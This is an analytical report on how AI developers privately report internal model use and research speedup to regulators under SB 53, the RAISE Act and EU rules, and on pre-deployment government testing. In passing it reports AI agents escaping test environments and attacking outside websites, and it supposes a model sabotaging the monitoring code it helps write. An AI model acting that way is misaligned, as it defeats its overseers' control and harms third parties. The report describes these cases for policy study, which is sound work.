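# Private reporting by AI developers to governments: whether it informs regulators without informing rivals, and how it changes what developers disclose

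## Why would a developer tell a government what it hides from rivals?

Companies that develop advanced AI increasingly give governments information that the public and other companies do not see. SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most capable ("frontier") models, requires the largest developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks they find in their own use of those models. Some developers also let government testers examine a model before release. The aim in both cases is to inform the government without informing competitors.

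In August 2026 Claude, Anthropic's model family, "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. On Anthropic's scale, a model leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. Anthropic published its figure, but suppose a second developer finds that its own models do a similarly large part of its research and has told nobody yet.

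*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the decisions a regulator would face on learning that a company's models do its research: what companies should have to report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research, and where to set regulatory thresholds given the real pace of automation. The regulator would also have an early warning, since such a company may reach dangerous capabilities sooner than its public products suggest.

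A rival would learn that the approach works and could shift computing power and staff toward it. An investor would probably value the company more highly, because faster research should bring better products sooner, though an investor who also expected a crackdown might not. Some of this information comes out anyway because of investors. Chan and colleagues expect companies with strong scores on research benchmarks to publish them for marketing and recruiting, and companies with weak scores to be more selective about what they publish.

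A developer that worries only about the regulator still has to think about the public, which might ask whether anyone is in control and whose alarm can lead a government to seek tougher rules. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes one such case. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked outside websites, and a researcher had left Anthropic warning that the technology could "kill all humans". Public alarm grew, and in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations for tougher rules, some of them from a bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

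### Speedup, and why outsiders cannot see it

The fact in this example is the developer's *research speedup*, which is how much faster its AI research goes because AI systems do part of it. This differs from the share of the work that AI does. Suppose a project used to take people 100 days, and AI now does 80 days' worth of that work ten times faster. If people do the other 20 days' worth at the old pace and the steps have to follow one another, the project takes 20 + 8 = 28 days, a speedup of about 3.6. In general, if AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the speedup is 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). With *p* at 80 percent, the speedup can never exceed 5, however fast the AI gets.

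Chan and colleagues make the same point without the arithmetic. A single activity that still needs people, such as setting the direction of research, can hold back a process that AI has otherwise taken over. Automating that last activity could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. So a regulator who wants to know the speedup needs a breakdown of where AI does the work and where people are still the bottleneck, and a rival would want the same breakdown.

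Neither governments nor rivals can learn about a developer's internal use by watching from outside. *Internal use* means a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including unreleased ones. A product on the market leaves traces, because users complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. Internal use leaves no such traces, as Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, so outsiders depend on what the company chooses to tell them. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, and Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available inside the company for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026).

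Kwon and Casper limit internal deployment to systems available only within the developing organisation. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) include any model that does privileged work for the developer, such as AI research, model evaluation or generating training data, whether or not customers can also use it. The broader definition better captures how AI speeds up research, because a model sold to the public can do as much of its developer's research as an unreleased one.

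When competitors can use what a firm discloses, the firm suffers a loss that economists call a *proprietary cost*. To inform a regulator without this loss, a developer needs *audience separation*, which means telling one audience something without the others learning it. A blog post can't achieve this because competitors can read it too. A *private channel* is meant to achieve it by having the developer inform a government body that keeps the information from the public and from competitors.

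### What a report on internal use could contain

SB 53 and similar laws leave developers a lot of discretion over what to write. Charnock and colleagues try to fill the gap by listing example disclosures in four categories and discussing what could go wrong if the information in each category got out.

| Category | Examples of what a developer could report | Possible harm from disclosure |
|---|---|---|
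| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on benchmarks of AI research; the share of internal inference (computing spent on running models) that goes to internally deployed models | Rivals learn research strategy and hear of new models early; they may speed up in response |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they run without human steering; how many changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews | Rivals learn workflows and new uses; high autonomy attracts public or regulatory scrutiny |
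| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and control systems; results of stress tests; scores on tests for misaligned behaviour | Attackers, or misbehaving models, learn where the gaps are; weak safeguards embarrass the developer |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; how staff report incidents; how often the company revises its practices | Poor internal processes come to light; other developers can excuse their own by pointing to someone worse |

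The harm from rivals comes mostly from disclosures about capabilities and usage. Disclosures about safeguards and governance can hurt a developer too, but mainly because of how attackers, customers and officials might act on them. A confidentiality rule written to protect trade secrets therefore addresses only some of the objections in the table.

A regulator would want to know how a company distributes its computing, because a shift towards internal models is one of the better signs that AI is taking over research. This information also exposes how the company divides its resources. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics of research automation and rate the commercial or personal sensitivity of each. They rate only two simply "high", the distribution of computing and the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a training run. They note that in 2024 many frontier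 companies had already stopped disclosing the computing used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model.

Information about model families is also sensitive, but only for a limited time. If a developer reports that its main internal model is not a variant of anything it sells, a competitor who reads this can infer a new pre-training run well before the model is released. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers tell auditors and regulators first and publish after a short delay. This seems right, since nobody gains much from hiding the ancestry of a model that is already on the market.

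Workflows keep their value for longer. A rival that learned where in its training pipeline another company uses models, and for what, could copy the arrangement without stealing any code. Some of the measures that Delaney and colleagues recommend would reveal similar information. Developers would report how their spending on running research models compares with the salaries of human researchers, and how much computing goes to experiments designed and coded by AI compared with those designed by people. These figures would show a regulator how far automation has gone, but they would also give a competitor something close to the company's research budget. Delaney and colleagues also expect that companies may hesitate to release models that materially speed up AI research, for fear of helping their competitors, which would make the most capable systems even less visible.

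Charnock and colleagues also worry that if a developer's public computing figures revealed a significant shift towards internal research, its competitors might feel compelled to accelerate their own. Unlike an ordinary proprietary cost, which falls on the disclosing firm, a faster race would harm everyone, including the public that the disclosure was supposed to protect. That gives a regulator its own reason to want some figures kept private. The size of the effect is hard to estimate. Charnock and colleagues offer no evidence that rivals have reacted this way, and they judge the risk of greater transparency minimal next to the benefit of better oversight. Competitors presumably already guess at each other's internal research, so a published number might confirm a suspicion more often than it would prompt them to speed up.

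Developers tend to leave sensitive items out of their reports when they have no private channel for them. Charnock and colleagues pick four disclosures that would bring significant benefit at little risk to companies: monitoring of concerning behaviour, the capability gap between internal and public models, safety mitigations, and the proportion of pipeline changes that human experts review. They add that a future version of the last measure that also tracked the defects found may belong in private summaries to regulators. They do not include the distribution of computing, which Chan and colleagues call a promising candidate for confidential reporting to governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Chan and colleagues rate staff surveys about productivity as low in sensitivity, partly because the answers are subjective, which also makes them weaker evidence.

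### Rivals, regulators and reputation

A developer that has measured its research speedup might keep the result secret because of competitors, or because it fears regulatory action or damage to its reputation. These motives are easy to confuse because a company can describe all of them as "confidentiality", but a private channel affects each one differently.

Private reporting is designed for developers that withhold information because they fear competitors. If the government body keeps the report to itself, rivals can't exploit the developer's proprietary information, and they won't see a shift in computing that could set off a race.

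Private reporting does not remove a developer's fear of the regulator, because the regulator receives the report. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate how far they have automated research "for fear of government intervention". In California, for example, Newsom unveiled recommendations on 18 November 2026 that include a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports. The recommendations would also let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. They are proposals for legislation and may never pass, but a developer that reports a large research speedup to California today is giving evidence to a state that is considering limits on something closely related.

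The developer also can't easily work out how high a number would prompt a government to intervene. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) observes that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish metrics of research automation, but neither has proposed thresholds at which those metrics would trigger limits. The likely reaction also depends on which government receives the report. Around the time Anthropic published its figures, President Donald Trump called fears about the technology "a hoax" and rejected new rules, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. A developer worried about intervention would have had less to fear that week from reporting to the federal government than to California's.

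Charnock and colleagues concede that a regulator may still find a company's practices inadequate when reports are private. They reply that developers gain from catching problems before these lead to incidents or enforcement. They also argue that developers have little incentive to mislead, because SB 53 makes them publish a safety framework against which others can later check their claims. The first argument is plausible for a faulty safeguard, which the developer would want to fix anyway. It is weaker for research speedup, because the company is trying to achieve the result that might alarm the regulator. The published framework helps only if somebody eventually learns the truth about internal use, and Charnock and colleagues list the difficulty of verifying reports as a limitation.

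A private channel only partly protects a developer's reputation. Customers and the public can't react to a report while it stays private, but the officials who read it may think less of the developer, and they may later make decisions about testing, contracts or new rules. Partial protection could still be worth having. Charnock and colleagues note that pressure to publish findings about internal governance might discourage a company from examining itself closely, and that companies can be less averse to scrutiny when outside reviewers promise confidentiality. If they are right, developers produce some information only because they expect to keep it from the public.

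Anthropic, however, has published measurements of its AI development where rivals can read them. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company explains that it did so because the world is considering whether to slow frontier development and the public needs more information. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a slowdown only days before, and a high figure for AI-led research supports his case, so publishing may have served both the company's reputation and its policy aims. Anthropic probably also gave up less of its competitive advantage than it would have by publishing other details. The figures that Mint reports are mostly percentages and counts, such as the share of research computing that goes to safety work, and a rival would learn little from them about how to rebuild the workflow behind them.

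Two questions remain about any private channel: whether the information stays confidential, and whether that confidentiality leads developers to tell a government more, or tell it more honestly, than they would in public. Kwon and Casper consider it legitimate for companies to worry that what they are forced to disclose could reach competitors through leaks, transparency laws or security breaches. A developer that doubts the channel's confidentiality has good reason to limit its reports to what it would let a competitor read. But even a fully confidential channel could produce empty reports if the developer's main fear is a cap on its research. A channel that sometimes leaks could also do little harm if the secrets are out of date by the time a rival learns them.

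## What must developers report in private, and who may read it?

In California, AI developers send their private reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's disaster response. The largest developers must regularly submit summaries of the risks of internal use (*internal-use summaries*). Developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, within 15 days of discovering them. A regulator interested in research speedup would rely mainly on the internal-use summaries, because developers must submit them even when nothing has gone wrong.

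Both duties come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Only a *large frontier developer* has to send summaries. This is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue, together with its affiliates, of more than $500 million the year before. Later fine-tuning counts towards the 10^26. A company that crosses the computing threshold but earns less must report incidents but does not have to send summaries.

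SB 53 also requires developers to publish documents, but these contain little about unreleased models. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party for some purpose other than developing or evaluating it. A company could therefore use a model for its own research for a year without having to publish a transparency report on it. It would still have to publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, but not the results of those assessments.

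The position is less clear once the company releases the model. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, reads the transparency report as including a summary of any internal-use assessment. This reading has some support, because the report must summarise the assessments a developer makes under its framework, and the framework must cover internal use. But it is probably wrong, because a separate provision of SB 53 sends internal-use summaries to Cal OES, and legislators removed internal-use assessments from the public documents shortly before they passed the bill.

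### What a summary has to contain

The duty to send summaries is in section 22757.12(d) of the state's Business and Professions Code, which SB 53 added. It covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from the internal use of a developer's frontier models, but the developer largely decides which assessments to make. It must follow its own published framework, so a developer that promises a thorough review every quarter has to carry out the review and summarise it, while one that promises little will have little to summarise. The section leaves open whether a developer that assessed nothing in a given quarter has to tell Cal OES so.

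"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning in SB 53. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
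- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Research speedup is not part of this definition, and SB 53 does not require developers to measure it. In the earlier example, the developer's projects finish 3.6 times faster because AI does most of the work. Its safety staff might ask whether the model could sabotage the monitoring code it helps write, run some tests, and conclude that the safeguards would catch any sabotage. A one-page summary of that work would probably satisfy section 22757.12(d) without mentioning the speedup. A more thorough assessment would include the speedup, because faster research leaves staff less time to find problems before the next model arrives, but SB 53 lets the developer choose which kind of assessment to do.

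Legislators did not list what internal-use summaries must contain, as they did for other documents. An incident report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short description, and whether the event was associated with internal use. A transparency report must cover seven basic items, and large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

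In August 2026, Cal OES's public reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, linked to a secure portal and quoted section 22757.12(d), but did not say what a summary should contain. The agency also has little express power to demand more. The only regulations that SB 53 specifically authorises it to adopt concern incident reporting, where it can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule. Requiring a list of contents, let alone a speedup figure, would probably take a new law.

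Developers have similar freedom over timing. The default is a summary every three months, but a developer can choose "another reasonable schedule" by informing Cal OES in writing, without needing the agency's approval. A court might have to decide whether an annual summary is reasonable for a company that starts using a new model internally every few weeks.

SB 53 prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The prohibition is not limited to public statements, so it probably also applies to a summary that only Cal OES reads.

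The prohibition is less certain to protect a regulator from a misleading speedup figure. If a developer reported a speedup of 1.5 after measuring 3.6, the figure would be false, but the state would have to show that it counted as a statement about catastrophic risk and that the error was material. Omitting the figure would be safer for the developer, because nothing requires it to include one.

The penalties are small for these companies. Under section 22757.15, a large frontier developer that fails to send a compliant summary, or that makes a prohibited false statement, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. For a company with revenue just above the $500 million threshold, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share.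 The penalty is also hard to apply to a thin summary because, without a list of required contents, it is unclear what counts as compliant.

A federal contract could narrow the duty further, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. If such a contract barred a company from describing certain work to anyone else, the company could presumably leave that work out of its summaries.

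### Who in the state government can read it

Section 22757.13(b) requires Cal OES to give developers a way to submit their summaries confidentially. The agency must take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to staff with a specific need to know and to protect the reports from unauthorised access. Section 22757.13(f) exempts the summaries from the California Public Records Act, so a rival can't get one by filing a records request. SB 53 contains no penalty for an official who leaks a summary, although other laws might apply.

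Section 22757.13(d) of SB 53 requires Cal OES to review the incident reports that developers submit, but the law does not require anyone there to read the internal-use summaries. Somebody presumably reads the summaries anyway, but that person may not be able to judge them, since assessing a claim about automated AI research takes knowledge that an emergency agency has not needed before.

The rules on passing reports to other officials also don't mention internal-use summaries. Section 22757.13(e) lets Cal OES and the attorney general send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, among other things. The natural reading is that the summaries stay at Cal OES, although one could argue that officials elsewhere sometimes have a "need to know" too.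 It would be strange for legislators to spell out who may receive incident reports but leave the more closely guarded summaries to an implication.

If the natural reading is right, most of the officials who could use a summary can't read it. Suppose the developer in the example reported its speedup of 3.6. Legislators drafting a limit on automated AI research would not see the number. The attorney general, who alone can sue over a false summary, has no express right to receive one either, and might learn of a problem only from a whistleblower. This restriction makes an honest report less useful to the state, but it also gives a developer that fears new rules less reason to understate its speedup, because the people reading the report can't impose a limit and can't easily pass the figure to anyone who can.

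SB 53 makes no provision for the industry-wide totals that Chan and colleagues suggested, and Cal OES has no clear way to share even anonymous totals from the internal-use summaries. From 1 January 2027, section 22757.13(g) requires the agency to send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about critical safety incidents, but the section does not include the summaries. Legislators could learn from the report how many incidents involved internal use, because developers must state this when they report an incident, but they would learn nothing about research speedup at companies without incidents.

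California's constitution requires legislators to justify a law that limits public access to government records. In section 6 of SB 53, the Legislature found that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident if released. The finding does not mention trade secrets, although other parts of SB 53 do. Publishing a speedup figure could help a rival catch up with a developer, but it seems unlikely to endanger the public unless it set off the kind of race that Charnock and colleagues worry about.

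This mismatch probably matters little in practice. The exemption from the Public Records Act applies to every summary regardless of its contents, so a developer does not have to prove that a particular figure is dangerous. The mismatch could matter more if someone challenged the exemption in court, or if legislators considered publishing the parts of a summary that are commercially sensitive but otherwise harmless.

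### How the assessments became private

An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the internal-use assessments public. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments that turned a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster into a broad transparency bill. He promised that the largest companies would publish their risk evaluations, with redactions to protect intellectual property.

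That version would have required a developer to post on its website any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, on a schedule set in its own safety protocol, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July. The developer could have redacted trade secrets, but it would have had to describe what kind of information it had removed and why, as far as it could without revealing the secrets, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

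Legislators dropped this plan in amendments of 5 September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in a second analysis under the same title for a hearing on 11 September, listed the change among several that had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Developers would no longer have to disclose internal-use assessments publicly and would instead send confidential summaries to Cal OES. Other listed changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed independent audits that would have started in 2030. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

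The committee had defended the July version by arguing that the most serious risks may emerge well before a company releases a model, and that publication would help "decisionmakers, experts, and the public" prepare for them. In September it repeated the point about early risks to justify sending summaries to Cal OES, although experts and the public would no longer be informed.

The change also removed the requirement that developers show where they had redacted their assessments. Under the July version, a company that cut its speedup figure would have had to indicate that it had removed, say, commercially sensitive data on research productivity. SB 53 kept the redaction rules, but only for documents that a developer publishes. A developer can leave the same figure out of a private summary without marking or explaining the gap, and Cal OES may never know that the figure exists.

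However, the July version would not have guaranteed that the state saw the figure either. The developer had to keep the unredacted assessment, but the committee's analysis describes no duty to hand it over. Under SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed, developers would have given redacted records to the public and the attorney general, and the attorney general could then have requested the unredacted copies, according to the committee. For research speedup, this arrangement looks better than what California ended up with, because rivals would have seen only the redacted version, while the attorney general would have known what to ask for.

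Industry groups objected to the summaries even though they would be confidential. In a letter that the committee reproduces, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet called a summary every three months unnecessary. They warned that cybercriminals, foreign adversaries or other "bad actors" might obtain the information unless Cal OES took serious steps to protect it. They preferred that developers not have to disclose confidential or proprietary information at all. Anthropic, by contrast, supported the bill and listed the confidential summaries among the practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed.

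The letter is some evidence that companies object to reporting even through a private channel, at least when they doubt the government's security. But lobbying groups often ask for more than they expect to get, and the letter came after the amendment had given them much of what they wanted. The letter also can't show how candid their members would be once the law applied to them.

### New York, the EU and the earlier federal duty

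Other governments have made different choices about what developers must report privately and who may see it.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) | US federal duty, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office | Department of Commerce |
| Content | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Same as California | Report on the model, its uses, risks and safeguards | Training plans, security of models, results of adversarial tests |
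| Timing | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the office agrees to | Around market release, with later updates | Ongoing; a proposed rule would have made it quarterly |
| Secrecy | Need-to-know access; exempt from records requests | Access for authorised staff; exempt from records requests | Duty to protect trade secrets and confidential business information | Confidential on request |
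| Onward sharing | Not mentioned for summaries | Allowed to other government bodies | Allowed between authorities under confidentiality rules | Disclosure if the President found that secrecy would harm national defence |

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is the law closest to California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would revise it, and the revision copied much of SB 53. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, describes the internal-use summary in almost the same words as SB 53. It sets no minimum content for the summary either, and does not mention research speedup.

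The two laws differ more on what the government can do with a summary. New York's office may share internal-use summaries, as well as incident reports, with other government bodies. It must consider sending them to the state's attorney general where appropriate, which provides a link that California's law lacks between the agency that receives a false summary and the official who can sue over it. When New York's office shares a report, it *may* consider the risk to trade secrets, whereas California's officials *must* strongly consider that risk when they share incident reports. New York also requires "reasonable" precautions to protect the summaries, a slightly looser standard than California's "necessary" ones.

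S. 8828 exempts the summaries from New York's public-records law and extends the exemption to reports that the office passes on. However, the exemption refers to internal-use reports under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably still apply the exemption to the summaries, since section 1421 requires the framework under which developers make these assessments. A developer with valuable figures to protect might still want the legislature to correct the reference.

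New York can also ask for more later. Its office may adopt regulations, and according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, it may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. It could require a measure of research speedup, or make developers publish information that they now give in private. From 2028 its annual report may include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, as long as this does not compromise trade secrets or security. That could include an industry-wide figure for research speedup. A charge on large frontier developers will fund the office, so it may also be better able to hire people who understand the reports.

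This flexibility makes New York's channel more useful to a regulator but less predictable for a developer. A company deciding in January 2027 whether to volunteer its speedup figure has to consider that the office might share it with other agencies or later require every developer to publish similar figures. Many companies will have to report to both states, and a company that sends both the same document can rely only on the weaker state's protections. It could tell New York less than it tells California, but each omission would make it harder to defend either summary as complete.

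The RAISE Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A California company that developed and used an unreleased model entirely on its own premises and servers outside New York could argue that it owed New York no summary for it. SB 53 has no such limit.

The EU relies more on private reporting to a regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that California makes developers publish the kind of information that developers in the EU disclose directly to regulators. The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and developers can show that they meet these duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. For each such model they release, signatories send a Model Report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

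Measure 7.1 of the Code comes closer than anything in the American state laws to requiring developers to report research speedup. Under it, a developer's report must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. A company whose model did most of its AI research would have to disclose that use, but not how much faster the research had become.

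A developer does not have to submit a Model Report until around the time it places a model on the EU market, so it can use an unreleased model to speed up research for months before the AI Office receives a report. Kwon and Casper identify a related problem: under the laws of 2025, systems tend to be assessed at a particular point, while companies keep changing the systems they use internally. California's quarterly summaries are better in this respect because they do not depend on a release.

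The EU is also more explicit about commercial secrets. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets that they obtain while applying the act. Authorities can still share information with one another and, under some conditions, with regulators outside the EU that have confidentiality arrangements with them. This express duty to protect trade secrets gives a developer worried about rivals more assurance when reporting its research speedup than California's finding about public safety does.

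The Commission can request the figure if developers don't volunteer it. Since August 2026 it has been able to use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, and these let it request any further information it needs to check whether a developer complies with the act. A developer that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore follow up on a vague description of how a model contributes to research. Cal OES has no comparable power under SB 53.

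The United States also briefly had a national reporting duty. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the President obtain information from industry for national defence. Companies developing or planning to develop models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Department of Commerce about their training, how they protected their models from theft, and how the models performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required these reports every quarter and covered training planned for the next six months.

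This duty applied earlier in development than SB 53 does, because companies had to report their plans before a model existed. Commerce would have known about a large training run before rivals could see its results, but the order did not require companies to report how much AI was speeding up the research behind the run. The Defense Production Act's secrecy rule was also stricter than California's in one way, since an official who deliberately disclosed protected information could go to prison for up to a year.

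President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the proposed rule. The reporting stopped, but the government did not have to return what companies had already told it. A developer deciding how much to report under today's laws is in the same position, because a later government can change how it uses information the developer has already handed over.

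## What do government testers see before a model is released?

Governments also learn about AI models by testing them. Some developers give officials *pre-deployment access*, which lets them test a model before its release. The testers set the model tasks and record what it does, so they depend less on the developer's account than Cal OES does when it reads a summary. A developer can't easily make a powerful model look weak to a competent tester, even if it describes the model in vague terms.

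The two main testing bodies are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. An executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and by October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* shows. Its agreements with developers predate the change, and CAISI remains the more familiar name.

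### What the agreements provide

CAISI had voluntary agreements with five developers by May 2026. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the other three, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The British arrangements are voluntary too. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations". In July 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI was getting pre-deployment access to the recent core models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports.

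Government testers get more access than paying customers do. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, because testers learn little about whether a model could carry out a cyberattack if it refuses to help with one. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards. According to Charnock and colleagues, both institutes have tested non-public versions of the two companies' classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous content. The testers found weaknesses, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. Developers therefore get expert help in return for giving access, but not for sending a summary to Cal OES.

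*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, proposes that developers and testers agree on standard names for levels of access: black-box, grey-box and white-box. Black-box testers see only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box testers can examine its inner workings. Government testers seem to get something in between. Neither NIST's announcement nor AISI's page mentions access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or to records of how a company's staff use the model.

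The two pages also leave out the terms a cautious developer would care about most: a minimum time for testing, confidentiality rules and who decides what to publish. The White House has been even more secretive about a separate voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, described in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It announced on 3 August 2026 that the framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the metrics or the start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) found that the framework was still unpublished in September. Developers presumably know what they have agreed to, but outsiders can't check whether the terms protect a company's secrets as well as SB 53 does,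 or how the institutes would handle a freedom-of-information request.

NIST says US government agencies can share information with each other. Evaluators from other agencies may take part in tests, and they give feedback through a group of national security experts called the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings and aim partly to inform the government about the state of international AI competition. These arrangements probably keep the information from rivals, but they let far more officials learn about a model than California's need-to-know rule does.

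Testers may also share some of what they learn with other governments. The British and American institutes agreed early on to share research findings and access to models. In May 2026 AISI agreed to share information on frontier capabilities with its Australian counterpart, according to *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, a British government press release. A developer that gives one government access therefore has to consider which other governments might learn the results.

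### Why a test can't measure research speedup

Suppose the developer in the running example, whose projects finish 3.6 times faster because AI does 80 percent of the work, gives AISI the model it uses. The testers find that it completes research tasks ten times faster than human experts, but they still don't know how much of the company's research it does. A second company with an identical model might use it for only 30 percent of its work. That company's speedup would be 1 / (0.7 + 0.03), or about 1.4, but its model would get the same test results.

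The table compares what a regulator could learn from testing with what it could learn from the disclosures that Charnock and colleagues propose.

| What a regulator wants to know | From testing the model | From the developer's report |
|---|---|---|
| How well the model does research tasks | Yes, on tasks the testers choose | Yes, if the developer includes its scores |
| Which research tasks the company gives it | No | Yes |
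| How much of the company's inference computing goes to internal models | No | Yes |
| How long it works without human steering | Only how long it *can* work | Yes |
| How many changes to the training pipeline a person reviews | No | Yes |
| Whether the information is accurate | The testers have seen the results themselves | Hard to verify |

Even the first row is less certain than it looks. Charnock and colleagues note that extra computing while a model runs can raise its effective capabilities far beyond what its training alone would suggest. Testers are limited by their budgets, while the developer can give the same model far more computing for a research problem it cares about. In a test AISI published in December 2026, a model broke into a simulated company network using about $50 worth of computing, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin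 en gelişmiş siber testini*. A developer could easily spend a thousand times that on an experiment.

Testers may also see a model late, because testing just before release misses most of the period in which the developer uses it only internally. CAISI may test some models earlier. NIST reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on state-of-the-art models that remain unreleased. But under a voluntary agreement, the developer still chooses which models to submit and when.

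The closest information to a measure of research speedup has come from a company. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic reported an average fourfold productivity gain among staff using its Mythos Preview model. Testing the model alone could not have produced that figure, because it depends on what the staff were doing and how they worked. The figure still doesn't measure research speedup, because bottlenecks elsewhere can hold up a project.

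CAISI has started to look at questions of this kind. In November 2026 it asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" usually means how much better people do a task with AI than without it. A regulator would learn much more from an uplift study of a developer's own researchers than from a benchmark score, but the testers would need access to the company's staff and projects as well as its model. In November OpenAI offered four private evaluators access closer to this, with source code, training data and discussions with its researchers available to them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

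Developers have less to lose from a model test than from a report on speedup. Rivals can test a model themselves once it is on the market, so early government access reveals little that they couldn't soon learn anyway, whereas a description of the company's workflows reveals information that the model's release would not. The fact that five companies were willing to sign agreements with CAISI is therefore weak evidence that they would be equally open about how they use their models.

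### What the institutes publish

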